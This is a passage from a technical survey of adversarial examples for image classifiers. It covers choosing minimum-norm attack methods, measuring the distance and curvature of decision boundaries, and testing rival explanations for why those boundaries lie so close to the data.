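At an L2 radius of 0.5, the usual value for CIFAR-10, one network trained against L∞ attacks kept 71.1% accuracy under AutoAttack. Another, trained against L1, L2 and L∞ attacks together, kept 58.9%. At larger radii, the second network becomes more robust than the first.

Scionis and colleagues therefore rank defences by the area under their curves. They build a defence frontier by taking, for each image, the largest distance found for any network in the set. A network's Defense Optimality Index is the area under its own curve divided by the area under this frontier. The two networks score 59.5% and 60.4%, so the one that was 12 points behind at a radius of 0.5 is slightly ahead on this index. A network trained against L1 attacks rises further, from 14th of 20 at that radius to third by area.

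The area under the curve is still an average, so it doesn't show whether a network resists small changes well and large ones badly. For a particular range of lengths, that part of the curve is more useful.

The curves can also reduce the number of queries needed to compare two models. More queries can only lower a curve, so if a new model's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an older model's curve after 12,000, it will stay below that curve. Scionis and colleagues suggest rejecting the new model at this point. But the older model's curve is also only an upper bound, and a stronger attack might lower it enough to change the result.

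### Choosing a method

For a quick estimate on an ordinary network, DDN with 100 steps is a sensible default. It uses 200 queries per image and needs little tuning. SuperDeepFool followed by a line search may need only a few dozen gradients, but neither AttackBench nor Scionis and colleagues tested it, so most of the evidence comes from its inventors. The trust region attack is also fast. On AttackBench's ordinary CIFAR-10 network, one version scored 87.6 with 81 queries and ran more than 20 times faster than DDN. But it succeeded on only 39% of images on the adversarially trained network, so it isn't suitable for defended models.

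A careful measurement on one model involves running several different attacks and keeping the shortest edit for each input. ALMA, PDGD and APGD with two losses are a good starting set, and DDN is worth adding because it did well on a wider range of networks. About 4,000 queries per image gave most of the benefit in the tests by Scionis and colleagues. Further queries are best used for restarts and runs aimed at particular classes, until the edits stop getting shorter. If the model's gradients may be masked, the set should also include an attack that doesn't use gradients and one that starts on the far side of the boundary.

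Neither comparison shows which method is best for reaching a named class. AttackBench ran untargeted attacks, and both studies counted any misclassification as a success, even in runs aimed at a particular class. The best evidence is the earlier targeted test of DDN, in which DDN's edits were nearly as short as the Carlini-Wagner attack's on MNIST and CIFAR-10. It makes sense to try DDN first, then run the Carlini-Wagner attack on inputs where DDN fails or the exact length matters. The program needs to check that each edit reaches the named class, because some "targeted" options accept any wrong class.

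With a very large model, the compute needed for each query matters most. On ImageNet, going from 200 to 2,000 queries shortened DDN's and ALMA's edits by only about 5 to 8%, so 100 steps of either (200 queries) is a reasonable start. DeepFool needs a gradient for each class it considers, so it should consider only the few classes with the highest logits. Neither comparison tested models beyond ImageNet classifiers, so before processing a whole dataset on a larger model, it is worth running a longer search on a small sample to see how much shorter the edits become.

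## Using the edits to measure the distance and curvature of boundaries

Each edit locates one point on the decision boundary, so many edits together can measure the boundary's shape. An edit's length estimates the distance to the boundary, its direction estimates which way the boundary faces, and the second derivatives of the margin at the edit's endpoint show how sharply the boundary bends. Researchers have used these measurements to explain why classifiers tolerate random noise far better than changes chosen to flip the decision, and to find out how training moves the boundary.

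### What one edit measures

An edit's length can only overstate the distance to the boundary, and the error is larger on networks where the search is worse at finding short edits. If a defended network seems to have a more distant boundary than an ordinary one, part of the difference may be search error.

The normal at a boundary point is the direction perpendicular to the boundary there. An edit that is too long may not point along the normal, as happened with DeepFool's edits on ResNet-18. The gradient of g at the endpoint is a safer way to get the normal, because it is always perpendicular to the boundary if the endpoint lies on it. Even if the search misses the nearest boundary point, the normal is then correct for the point it found.

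The curvature of a plane curve at a point is 1 divided by the radius of the circle that best fits the curve there. A circle of radius 2 has curvature 0.5, and a straight line has curvature 0. A boundary in many dimensions can bend by different amounts in different directions. To measure how much it bends in one direction, we cut the boundary with a plane that contains the normal and that direction, and take the curvature of the resulting curve.

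The principal directions come from repeating this in order. We find the direction along the boundary with the largest curvature, then the direction with the largest curvature among those perpendicular to it, and so on. The curvatures in these directions are the principal curvatures, and a CIFAR-10 boundary has 3,071 of them. For a direction v of length 1 along the boundary, the formula is

curvature = −vᵀHv / ‖∇g‖₂

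where H is the matrix of second derivatives of g, and vᵀHv is the second derivative of g along v. With this sign, a positive curvature means that the boundary bends around the input, and a negative one means that it bends away.

In the earlier ellipse example, the second derivative along the boundary at the nearest point is −2.13 and the gradient has length 7.76. The curvature is therefore 0.27, which corresponds to a circle of radius 3.6. At the endpoint of DeepFool's edit, which lies well past the boundary, the same formula gives 0.23, which is 17% too low. A line search back to the boundary reduces the error to less than 2%.

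Paiton and colleagues point out that if the boundary has positive curvature at the point nearest the input, its radius of curvature there must be larger than the distance to the input. Otherwise the boundary would bend so tightly that neighbouring points on it would be closer to the input. An edit that breaks this rule is not the shortest, but one that obeys it may still be far too long. For example, the edit to the far side of the ellipse obeys the rule but is about three times the minimum length.

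Second derivatives don't capture the curvature of a ReLU network's decision boundary, because the network is piecewise linear. They are zero inside each piece, and the boundary bends only at the creases between pieces. Paiton and colleagues avoided this problem by training networks with ELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU. One can also compare the gradients at two nearby points instead.

Published curvature formulas disagree. Several remove the part of H that lies along the normal, which works only after scaling the gradient to length 1. A formula in Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 thesis omits the scaling. Paiton and colleagues tested it on spheres, where every principal curvature is 1 divided by the radius, and found errors as large as 150,000. They also reject the formula in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016), which does scale the gradient.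 But every error they report for that formula is exactly what one extra zero in the list of curvatures would cause, and the formula gives the right answer once the zero is left out.

### Why noise has to go farther

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, compared the shortest edit with a change in a random direction. Suppose that a straight boundary lies at distance r, and let c be the component of a random unit vector along the normal. Each unit of travel brings us closer to the boundary by c, so we reach it after a distance of r/|c|. (If c is negative, we have to travel backwards along the same line.)

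The squared components of a unit vector in d dimensions add up to 1. For a random direction they all have the same average, so c² averages 1/d and |c| is typically about 1/√d. A random change therefore has to be on the order of √d times as long as the shortest edit.

For a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55, so if the shortest edit has length 0.1, a random change typically needs a length of about 5.5. The factor varies a lot by direction. Half of random directions need more than 82 times the shortest length, and about one in 20 needs less than 28 times.

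This explains how a classifier can classify very noisy images correctly and still be fooled by a small edit. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each pixel has a length of about σ√d, but its component along the normal has a standard deviation of only σ. In the MNIST experiment by Szegedy and colleagues, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.3 and a length of about 8.4, while the average edit had a length of 1.6. To cross a flat boundary 1.6 away, the noise would need a component along the normal more than five standard deviations from zero. This would be very rare, which is consistent with the network still classifying 95% of the noisy images correctly.

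Fawzi and colleagues also considered partly random changes, in which they pick m random directions and look for the shortest edit that combines them. The part of the boundary's normal that lies within these directions has a length of about √(m/d), so the edit has a length of about r√(d/m). When m is 1% of d, the edit is only about ten times as long as the shortest edit in any direction. In one demonstration, they built an edit entirely from copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", and it flipped the decision without visibly changing the image.

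A curved boundary can break the rule. On the way to the boundary, a random change moves about r√(d/m) sideways. Over a sideways distance s, a boundary with curvature κ departs from a flat one by about κs²/2, which here is κr²d/(2m). This is small compared with r only if κr is small compared with m/d. The proof for curved boundaries similarly requires κr to be at most 0.2m/d, divided by a factor close to 1 when m is large. For m = d/100, the radius of curvature must be at least 500 times the boundary distance.

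Fawzi and colleagues could not compute κ for a deep network because it depends on the most sharply curved point of the whole boundary between two classes, so they tested the prediction instead. For four networks, they divided the measured ratio of the two lengths by √(d/m) and averaged the result over 1,000 images. The averages were between 1.00 and 1.10 for every m down to d/100. Both lengths came from a search similar to DeepFool, so errors that lengthen both by the same proportion cancel in the ratio. They did not test single random directions, for which the theory requires a much flatter boundary.

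### Flat in most directions, curved in a few

Universal perturbations, which are single changes that flip the decision on many different inputs, gave researchers another reason to study curvature. *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017) considers whether flat boundaries could explain them. The boundary's normals near different images lie mostly in a small subspace, so a change within that subspace has a fair chance of lining up with many of them. But this subspace usually has more dimensions than there are classes, and the flat model then guarantees only a rather large universal perturbation.

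A change parallel to a flat boundary never crosses it, but it does cross a boundary that curves around the input. If the boundaries near many images curve in the same directions, one change can cross them all.

In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) measured the principal curvatures of the decision boundary at the ends of DeepFool's edits to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. In two networks, most of the curvatures were close to zero and a few were large. To see whether different images shared the curved directions, they extracted common directions from 100 training images and measured the curvature in those directions near 1,000 new images. The curvature was much higher in these directions than in random ones.

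They then took the 200 most curved shared directions and calculated how much of various changes lay within them:

| Change | LeNet | Network in Network |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Difference between two images | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| DeepFool edit | 0.64 | 0.60 |

Each figure is the length of the part of the edit or noise that lies within the 200 curved directions, divided by its total length. Chance alone gives √(200/3072), or 0.255, which matches the result for noise. The curved directions are only 6.5% of the total, but they account for about 41% of the edits' squared length on LeNet and 36% on Network in Network, much more than for noise. Noise restricted to these directions also caused far more errors than noise perpendicular to them.

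The sign of the curvature is less certain. According to the paper's text, the average curvature is negative near original images and positive near edited ones, but the table shows the opposite in 93 to 97% of cases. The sign should differ between the two, because an edited image lies on the other side of the same stretch of boundary. Fawzi and colleagues used this difference to detect edited images, with over 95% accuracy on GoogLeNet for DeepFool's edits and lower accuracy for longer ones. Their printed formula also omits the gradient's scaling, so anyone repeating the measurement should add it.

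*Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* shows that the curvature of the boundary can grow exponentially with depth in a network with random weights. Training, however, seems to leave strong curvature in only a few directions. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) reports that these directions act as the features that determine the class. Moving an image along the flat directions left the scores of all classes nearly unchanged over a wide range of distances.

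### Fifty perpendicular edits for each image

A single edit finds one nearby point of the boundary. Paiton and colleagues wanted to know in how many different directions the boundary is close. They used 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, and repeated the search for each image:

1. Find the shortest edit.
2. Find the shortest edit that is perpendicular to it.
3. Continue in the same way, making each new edit perpendicular to all the earlier ones, until there are 50.

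The search kept pixels in their valid range throughout, because clipping an edit afterwards changes its direction. In a test on 100 MNIST images, the clipping used in two earlier studies left no pair of vectors that were meant to be perpendicular exactly so.

The search found all 50 edits for every image, on both an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one. The table shows how many of the 100 images had a first or tenth edit within a given L2 length. These counts are calculated from the accuracies that Paiton and colleagues report.

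| Length at most | Ordinary, first edit | Ordinary, tenth edit | Adversarial training, first edit | Adversarial training, tenth edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

A single flat boundary could not produce these results. If the first edit is the shortest, it meets the boundary at a right angle, so any direction perpendicular to the edit runs parallel to the boundary and never reaches it.

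Real searches are less exact, and a first edit that is slightly off the normal leaves room for a second one. We can allow for this. Suppose that k perpendicular edits with lengths L₁ to L_k all reach one flat boundary at distance r. The direction of edit i then has a component of at least r/L_i along the normal. The squares of a unit vector's components along perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so

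(r/L₁)² + … + (r/L_k)² ≤ 1

If none of the edits is longer than L, it follows that r ≤ L/√k.

CIFAR-10 has nine classes besides the original, so at least six of the 50 edits must lead to the same class. If the boundary with that class were flat, the distance to it would be at most 1/√6, or about 41%, of the length of the longest of those six edits. Ignoring range limits, either the search missed an edit less than half as long as that one, or the boundary is not a single flat surface. It may bend around the input or consist of several pieces that face different ways. Such results are evidence against the idea that adversarial examples are rare, isolated points.

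To see what happens between the edits, Paiton and colleagues searched for the boundary along 100 random directions in the subspace spanned by the first few edits. As they added more edits to the subspace, the distances to the boundary grew smoothly but more and more slowly. In a few cases, the boundary was much farther away in a direction between two edits than along either of them.

These averages leave out every direction in which the boundary lay beyond the permitted pixel range. For the ordinary network, this left as few as 40% of the directions. The excluded directions probably include those in which the boundary is farthest away, so the averages don't show that the boundary is close throughout the subspace.

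Paiton and colleagues measured curvature for 50 of the images. (Their main text mentions 50 boundary points, but an appendix describes ten edits for each image.) Every point had both positive and negative principal curvatures. The boundary curved much more strongly in the subspaces spanned by the edits than in random subspaces, in line with the 2017 results. For the ordinary network, the mean curvature near the images tended to be negative.

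Adversarial training moved the boundary farther from the images and also flattened it. The flattening was strongest in the subspaces spanned by the edits and weaker in random ones. For eight of the ten original classes, adversarial training also increased the variety of classes that the edits reached. Results were similar for a larger network, WideResNet-70-16, although its curvature test used only ten images. The training method affected the results more than the architecture did.

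On MNIST, most images have pixels close to 0 or 1, which leaves less room for edits. The search found fewer than 30 perpendicular edits for over 95% of those images. The limit of 50 on CIFAR-10 came from the available computing time, so it doesn't show how many such directions exist.

### What training does to the boundary

Mickisch and colleagues measured how the distance to the decision boundary changed during training. After each epoch, or pass through the training data, they ran DeepFool on 1,000 randomly chosen images. Their main example is a network trained for 40 epochs on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. The average L2 distance jumped after the first epoch and then declined, even as accuracy improved. Training images were about as far from the boundary as test images.

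They considered two explanations and found evidence against both. The first was overfitting, but test error was still falling while the boundary moved closer. The second was that the network was too small to be both accurate and robust, but the same architecture kept a larger distance to the boundary under adversarial training, in which edited images replaced half of each training batch. With this training, the distance fell only slightly on Fashion-MNIST, and on MNIST it tended to rise, ending at nearly twice the value for ordinary training.

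Misclassified images lay much closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones, and training moved the boundary even closer to them. Mickisch and colleagues suggest that this happens because minimizing the loss moves the boundary toward these images until they are classified correctly. Once the boundary has passed an image, the network classifies it correctly, but the image is still close to the boundary and lowers the average distance for correctly classified images.

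All these distances are the lengths of edits found by DeepFool, so a decline could mean that the boundary moved closer or that DeepFool's edits came closer to the minimum. DeepFool can also overestimate the distance especially badly on adversarially trained networks, which would exaggerate the benefit of adversarial training. The exact distances that Carlini and colleagues computed with Reluplex are better evidence for that benefit. Mickisch and colleagues recommend checking their results with other attacks and lower bounds.

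Other training methods try to increase the distance directly, such as MMA training, which Gavin Ding and colleagues published in 2020 and which maximises the margin in input space. This can work because raising g by a small amount a at the endpoint of an edit moves the boundary there outward by about a/‖∇g‖₂. In the straight-line example, raising g by 0.5 moves the boundary from 2 to 2.1. But if the boundary is almost as close in dozens of other directions, moving it in one direction gains little, so the trainer has to keep finding new edits.

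Curvature regularisation penalises bending during training. Paiton and colleagues note that a 2019 version by Moosavi-Dezfooli and others uses the second derivatives of the cross-entropy loss, which differ from the curvature of the boundary. For example, a linear classifier has a flat boundary but a curved cross-entropy loss.

Making the margin more linear can move the boundary farther away or closer. In the ellipse example, the distance estimated from the gradient at the start is 0.667, but the true distance is 0.464, so removing the second derivatives would increase the true distance. In the example g = 10 − 3d₁ − 4d₂ + d₁², the estimate is 2 and the true distance is 2.21, so removing the second derivative would decrease it.

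### How much boundary there is

Distance and curvature describe the boundary near particular inputs. In *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume*, Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko estimate its total size within a region. For a boundary in a plane, the size is a length, and for one in three dimensions it is an area. In higher dimensions they call it the surface volume. Their method measures a thin band around the boundary:

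1. Choose a region of the input space and draw random points from it.
2. Run an attack on each point to see whether another class lies within a small distance ε.
3. Multiply the share of successes by the volume of the region to estimate the volume of the band.
4. Divide by the thickness of the band, 2ε, to estimate the surface volume.

Suppose the boundary is a circle of radius 1 inside a 4 by 4 square, and ε is 0.01. About 0.785% of random points lie within ε of the circle, so the band has an area of about 0.126. Dividing by the band's width, 0.02, gives about 6.28, the circumference. The number of points needed doesn't depend directly on the number of dimensions, so the method is practical for images.

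Burfitt and colleagues trained networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 with different dropout rates (the share of units switched off at random during training). The more accurate convolutional networks had smaller boundaries. For fully connected networks, the relationship varied by dataset. These are correlations within each set of networks, so they don't establish that shrinking a boundary would improve accuracy.

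If the attack misses another class within ε, the band looks too thin and the boundary too small, whereas the same failure makes distances look too large. The experiments use the fast gradient sign method, which works well at short range but fails when the gradient vanishes. Burfitt and colleagues saw this happen far from the boundary in networks trained for too long, and they advise using a different attack there.

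The attack also measures ε in the L∞ norm, so the Euclidean thickness of the band around the boundary depends on the direction of the boundary's normal, w. The thickness is 2ε‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, and for a CIFAR-10 image the ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ can be anything from 1 to 55. Comparing two networks by Euclidean surface volume is fair only if this ratio is similar for both.

Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, study a related quantity that accounts for where the data lie. Their boundary susceptibility probability, B_r, is the probability that an input drawn from the data lies within L2 distance r of a point with a different predicted class. Minimum-norm edits give a direct estimate of B_r, which is the share of inputs whose edit has length at most r. Edits longer than the true minimum make the estimate too low.

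They prove that B_r and ordinary accuracy together largely determine how much damage an attack can do. For a two-class classifier, the damage is the error rate under the worst changes of length up to r, minus the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve on unaltered inputs. This difference is between (E + B_r)/2 and E + B_r, where E is the classifier's excess error on unaltered inputs. If E is 2% and B_r is 10%, the difference is between 6% and 12%.

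Zhang, Peng and Yang mention an earlier paper that calls this probability "boundary volume", but the probability differs from the surface volume that Burfitt and colleagues measure. A classifier can have a very large surface volume and a small B_r if its boundary lies mostly in regions without data.

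## Why the boundary is so close: rival explanations and their tests

An accurate image classifier separates the classes well, yet a change too small to notice can move almost any image into another class's region. Tanay and Griffin (2016) call this the adversarial examples paradox in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. The rival explanations lead to different predictions about where minimum-norm edits end, whether several networks share them, and what they look like.

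### Rare pockets

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that misclassified inputs lie in "pockets" of extremely low probability. Random sampling would almost never hit a pocket, but nearly every image would have one close by, just as every real number has rational numbers close to it. Tanay and Griffin illustrate the idea with a classifier that sorts numbers into positive and negative but gets every rational number wrong. A real number picked at random is almost certainly irrational, so random testing would almost certainly miss the errors, even though every number has misclassified numbers arbitrarily close to it.

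If this were the explanation, a minimum-norm edit would end in a tiny region, and going slightly further in the same direction would often restore the original class. Goodfellow and colleagues moved an MNIST image different distances along the gradient-sign direction and found that the wrong predictions filled long, unbroken stretches. They plotted only one image, but the perpendicular edits that Paiton and colleagues found near every test image are also evidence against isolated pockets.

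Pockets also don't easily explain why different models make the same mistake. Goodfellow and colleagues made edits against a maxout network and tested them on a linear softmax classifier. When both models were wrong, they chose the same class 84.6% of the time. The errors also don't seem to be quirks of single networks. Such quirks should cancel out in a group, but edits made against twelve maxout networks together still produced an error rate of 91.1%.

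### Small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. If a linear score has n weights of average absolute size m, a gradient-sign step of size ε changes the score by εmn. With ε = 0.01 and m = 0.1, the score changes by 0.01 for 10 inputs but by about 3.1 for the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image.

On this view, less linear models should better resist adversarial changes. A shallow RBF network is less linear because its response fades with distance from a stored pattern. It misclassified 55.4% of MNIST images under gradient-sign changes of 0.25, compared with 99.9% for the linear softmax classifier, and its average confidence in the wrong answers was 1.2%. Goodfellow and colleagues note, however, that such networks do not generalise well.

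Tanay and Griffin object that the score also grows with the number of inputs, so the change in the score need not grow relative to the score. They enlarged the MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, added a little noise, and trained a linear SVM on each version. Both SVMs had an error rate of 2.7%. The L2 change needed to make them misclassify 99% of images rose from 4.6 to 31, which is a root mean square change of about 0.16 per pixel in both cases. Enlarging an image adds little new information, so the test shows that the number of pixels alone doesn't matter. It is weaker evidence about the effect of adding thousands of independent inputs.

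A small edit can flip a linear classifier with score w·x when |w·x| is much smaller than ‖w‖₂, according to *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024). This condition follows from the distance formula for a straight boundary. Having many dimensions can help meet it but doesn't guarantee it. In one of Tanay and Griffin's examples, the left half of each 100 by 100 image is noise, and the right half is black for one class and white for the other. A linear SVM learns to ignore the left half. The shortest edit that reaches the boundary turns the right half grey and has a length of about 35. A person would also place the resulting image between the two classes.

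*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear explanation on deep networks by computing exactly where a network passes from one linear piece to the next along a line. If the explanation held strictly, an image and its gradient-sign edit would lie in the same piece. They did not, and lines in gradient-sign directions crossed more pieces than lines in random directions. The paper concludes that the explanation's basic assumption is false. But a network can be nearly linear along a line that crosses many pieces, because the number of pieces doesn't measure how sharply the function bends between them. Carlini and Wagner found that the target class's logit changed almost linearly as they moved from an image to its edited version.

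Adversarial training moves the boundary farther from the inputs while making it flatter, which is harder to reconcile with the linearity explanation. If too much linearity were the main reason the boundary is so close, we would expect a flatter boundary to be closer.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) give the number of dimensions a different role in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*. For a synthetic dataset of points on spheres, they prove an upper limit on the average distance to the nearest error. The limit depends on the error rate but not on the model, and the networks they trained came close to it. Such a limit exists because nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to any given equator. For example, if the errors fill a cap containing 1% of the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, a typical point is only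 about 0.1 from the cap.

If the error rate also determined the distance for real images, more accurate networks would have more distant boundaries. Szegedy and colleagues found the opposite in their MNIST experiments, where changing the decisions of their least accurate linear classifier took edits more than twice as long as for the sigmoid networks. The sigmoid networks made too few errors to explain why their boundaries were so close.

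### A tilted boundary

Natural images lie close to a surface, called the data manifold, that has far fewer dimensions than the input space. Tanay and Griffin point out that a boundary can separate the classes properly on this surface and still pass close to the data just off the surface. This happens when the boundary tilts along a direction in which the data hardly vary.

Suppose the score is x₁, and an input has a score of 1. The boundary is then 1 away. Now change the score to x₁ + 10x₂, where x₂ varies by only about 0.01 from one input to another. At a score of 1, the boundary distance is

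1/√(1² + 10²) ≈ 0.1

although x₂ adds noise of only about 0.1 to the score. The shortest edit is about (−0.01, −0.1). It changes x₂ by ten times its usual variation, which ordinary inputs practically never do, so a test set gives no warning. If x₁ and x₂ are independent and normally distributed around zero, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.01, a formula from the paper shows that the tilt changes only 3.2% of predictions.

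A minimum-norm edit should therefore point mostly along directions of low variance. Tanay and Griffin tested this with linear SVMs on the MNIST 3s and 7s. They measured the boundary's tilt as the angle between the weight vector and the line joining the average 3 and the average 7. The angle was about 4 degrees with the strongest regularisation and about 83 degrees with the weakest. Test error was lowest at an intermediate level of regularisation. As regularisation weakened and the classifier began to overfit, the weight vector shifted towards low-variance directions and came to look like random noise, and the edits became shorter.

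Tanay and Griffin suggest that deep networks suffer from a nonlinear version of the same overfitting. Their SVM results don't establish this, and there is evidence against it. Goodfellow and colleagues found that dropout, pretraining and averaging several models, all of which reduce overfitting, did not make networks much less vulnerable. Even for linear classifiers, regularisation only helped when it acted on the raw pixels. After a preprocessing step that rescales all directions to equal variance, changing an image by a pixel distance of around 10⁻¹⁸ could flip the SVM's answer, yet its test error was only 1.5%.

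If overfitting is the cause, the directions of the edits should be useless for classifying new images.

### Useful features that people don't notice

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested that prediction in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* and found the opposite. They define a feature as any function that maps an input to a number. With two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every input. A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful. Training rewards any useful feature, whether or not a person would notice it, so an edit can flip the decision by changing only non-robust features.

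Their main experiment had four steps:

1. Choose a target class for each training image.
2. Make a small edit so that an ordinary network assigns the image to the target class.
3. Relabel the edited image with the target class, so that it looks mislabelled to a person.
4. Train a new network on these images alone, and test it on unedited images with their correct labels.

They chose the targets either at random or by a fixed rule, such as labelling every edited dog "cat". The table gives the accuracy on unedited test images.

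| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Edited images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Edited images, targets fixed by original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most convincing, because a network that had learned from the visible content would have labeled ordinary dogs "cat" and done worse than guessing. The edits must therefore have contained information that also holds for new images, which overfitting and isolated pockets cannot explain. These edits had a fixed budget, and the first network confidently assigned the edited images to the target class. A minimum-norm edit stops where two classes tie, so a new network might learn less from it.

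In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues altered the training images so that, as far as possible, only the features used by an adversarially trained network remained informative. Ordinary training on these images produced a fairly robust network. When they used an ordinary network's features instead, the trained network had good accuracy but almost no robustness. So vulnerability depends on the data as well as the training method.

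Shared features could also explain why edits transfer between networks. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on relabelled images made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by edits made to fool the ResNet-50.

The online journal *Distill* published a discussion of the paper in 2019, with responses from Ilyas and colleagues. Gabriel Goh found that a little of the accuracy with random targets could come from robust features that the edits had also changed. This cannot explain the result with fixed targets, where relying on robust features would lead to the wrong class. Goh also showed that a robust feature combined with a useless, fragile one can meet the paper's definition of a "non-robust feature". Ilyas and colleagues accept this but reply that a network trained on edits to such features would not have classified new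 images correctly.

Preetum Nakkiran's reply limits the claim more seriously, because he constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer to other networks and from which a new network learns nothing useful. Ilyas and colleagues agree that such examples exist and say that their results don't exclude other causes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these cases "adversarial bugs" and treats them as blind spots in one set of weights, separate from edits that use non-robust features.

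It is less clear what the non-robust features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them respond to small parts of recognisable things, such as a cat's whiskers, rather than to meaningless patterns in the dataset. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful they are, arguing that truly useful features should be enough to learn good general representations of images, as natural features are.

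Non-robust features can produce the tilted boundary described above. For two normally distributed classes with independent features, the most accurate classifier weights each feature by its class mean divided by its variance. Suppose x₁ has means of ±1 and a variance of 1, while x₂ has means of ±0.001 and a variance of 0.0001. The best weights are then 1 and 10, so the score is x₁ + 10x₂. Using x₂ raises accuracy from 84.13% to 84.25%, but it cuts the distance to the boundary for an input with a score of 1 from 1 to about 0.1. The tilt is not overfitting here, because it slightly improves accuracy on new inputs.

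### Short distances along the directions the network uses

In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020), Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues asked whether the boundary is close only in directions that help tell the classes apart. They began with synthetic data in 100 dimensions, where one direction separated the classes and the other 99 contained only noise. They trained a network with ten hidden layers and used DeepFool to find the shortest edit within various sets of directions.

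| Directions the edit may use | Median distance |
|---|---|
| The separating direction | 2.50 |
| All 99 noise directions | 12.36 |
| Three random directions | 27.90 |
| Three random noise directions | 102.0 |

(The printed formula puts the classes 10 apart, but the distances make sense only if they are 5 apart.) DeepFool's edits can be longer than necessary, but search error is unlikely to explain a fortyfold difference. If the boundary were flat, the first two rows would correspond to a tilt of about 11 degrees, which hardly shortens the minimum-norm edit. But the noise in this experiment had a standard deviation of 1, so the data had none of the low-variance directions that tilting requires.

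Researchers split real images into frequencies, from broad areas of light and dark (low) to fine detail (high). On MNIST and ImageNet, the boundary was close in low-frequency directions and far in high-frequency ones. On CIFAR-10, the distance varied less across frequencies.

To test whether this was a property of the networks rather than the data, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks. On MNIST and ImageNet, the short distances moved to the high frequencies, though the pattern was not an exact mirror image. When they trained a network on CIFAR-10 images with the high frequencies removed, the boundary moved far away in those directions, and the network still classified about 90% of test images correctly. Training a network on the original images and then for a few more epochs on the filtered ones had a similar effect.

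These tests change the data and observe the effect on the boundary, so they are stronger evidence than a correlation. They support the view that short edits follow features the network has learned to use. Unlike the relabelling experiment, they don't show whether each of those features is useful on new images.

### The dimpled manifold

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, also start from the data manifold. They propose that training first brings the boundary close to this surface everywhere, then bends it into shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side. The boundary therefore stays just off the surface near every image. A minimum-norm edit should leave the surface almost at right angles and look like noise, because it doesn't move toward any other natural image. A flat, tilted boundary, by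 contrast, gets farther away as one moves along the surface into a class's region.

They reported that edits were nearly perpendicular to the surface, but this is weak evidence because random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually nearly perpendicular to it too. If the surface near a CIFAR-10 image had 30 dimensions, a random direction would typically make an angle of about 84 degrees with it. A convincing test has to show that edits are closer to perpendicular than random directions are, or that the boundary follows the surface in places far from any other class.

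If edits only move images off the surface, it is also not obvious why a network trained on the edited images in the relabelling experiment should classify unedited images correctly. Shamir and colleagues argue that their model can explain this, but their explanation requires the movement off the surface to carry information about the class that other networks can learn. That makes the movement hard to distinguish from a non-robust feature.

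### Features that share directions inside the network

A network layer can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not at right angles to each other, which researchers call superposition. A "feature" here is any concept the network represents, whether or not it is useful for the classification. Because the directions overlap, changing one feature also changes the values the network computes for others, which is called interference.

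Suppose a layer with two dimensions represents features a, b and c as three directions 120 degrees apart. Reading off a then gives

a − ½b − ½c

If the decision depends only on whether this reading is positive, an attacker can flip it by raising b and c as well as by lowering a. The gradient is (1, −½, −½), with length 1.22, so at a reading of 1 the boundary is 0.82 away instead of 1. With n features spread evenly over m dimensions, the distance is multiplied by √(m/n). A hundred features in ten dimensions would reduce it to 0.32. Real networks are not linear, but the example shows how changes to irrelevant features can together change the class.

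Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that superposition may be a major cause of adversarial examples, or even the primary one. In small artificial networks, changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and adversarial training changed the amount of superposition. In ResNet18, a standard image network, they tested only whether adversarial training changed superposition. It did, but adversarial training also changes much else, so this result doesn't show that superposition had made the network vulnerable.

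*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) describes how the effect could carry over from one network to another. Correlations in the data influence how a network arranges its features, and the arrangement determines which edits work, so networks trained on similar data would have similar weaknesses. The paper tests this in controlled settings where narrow layers force features to share dimensions, and concludes that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

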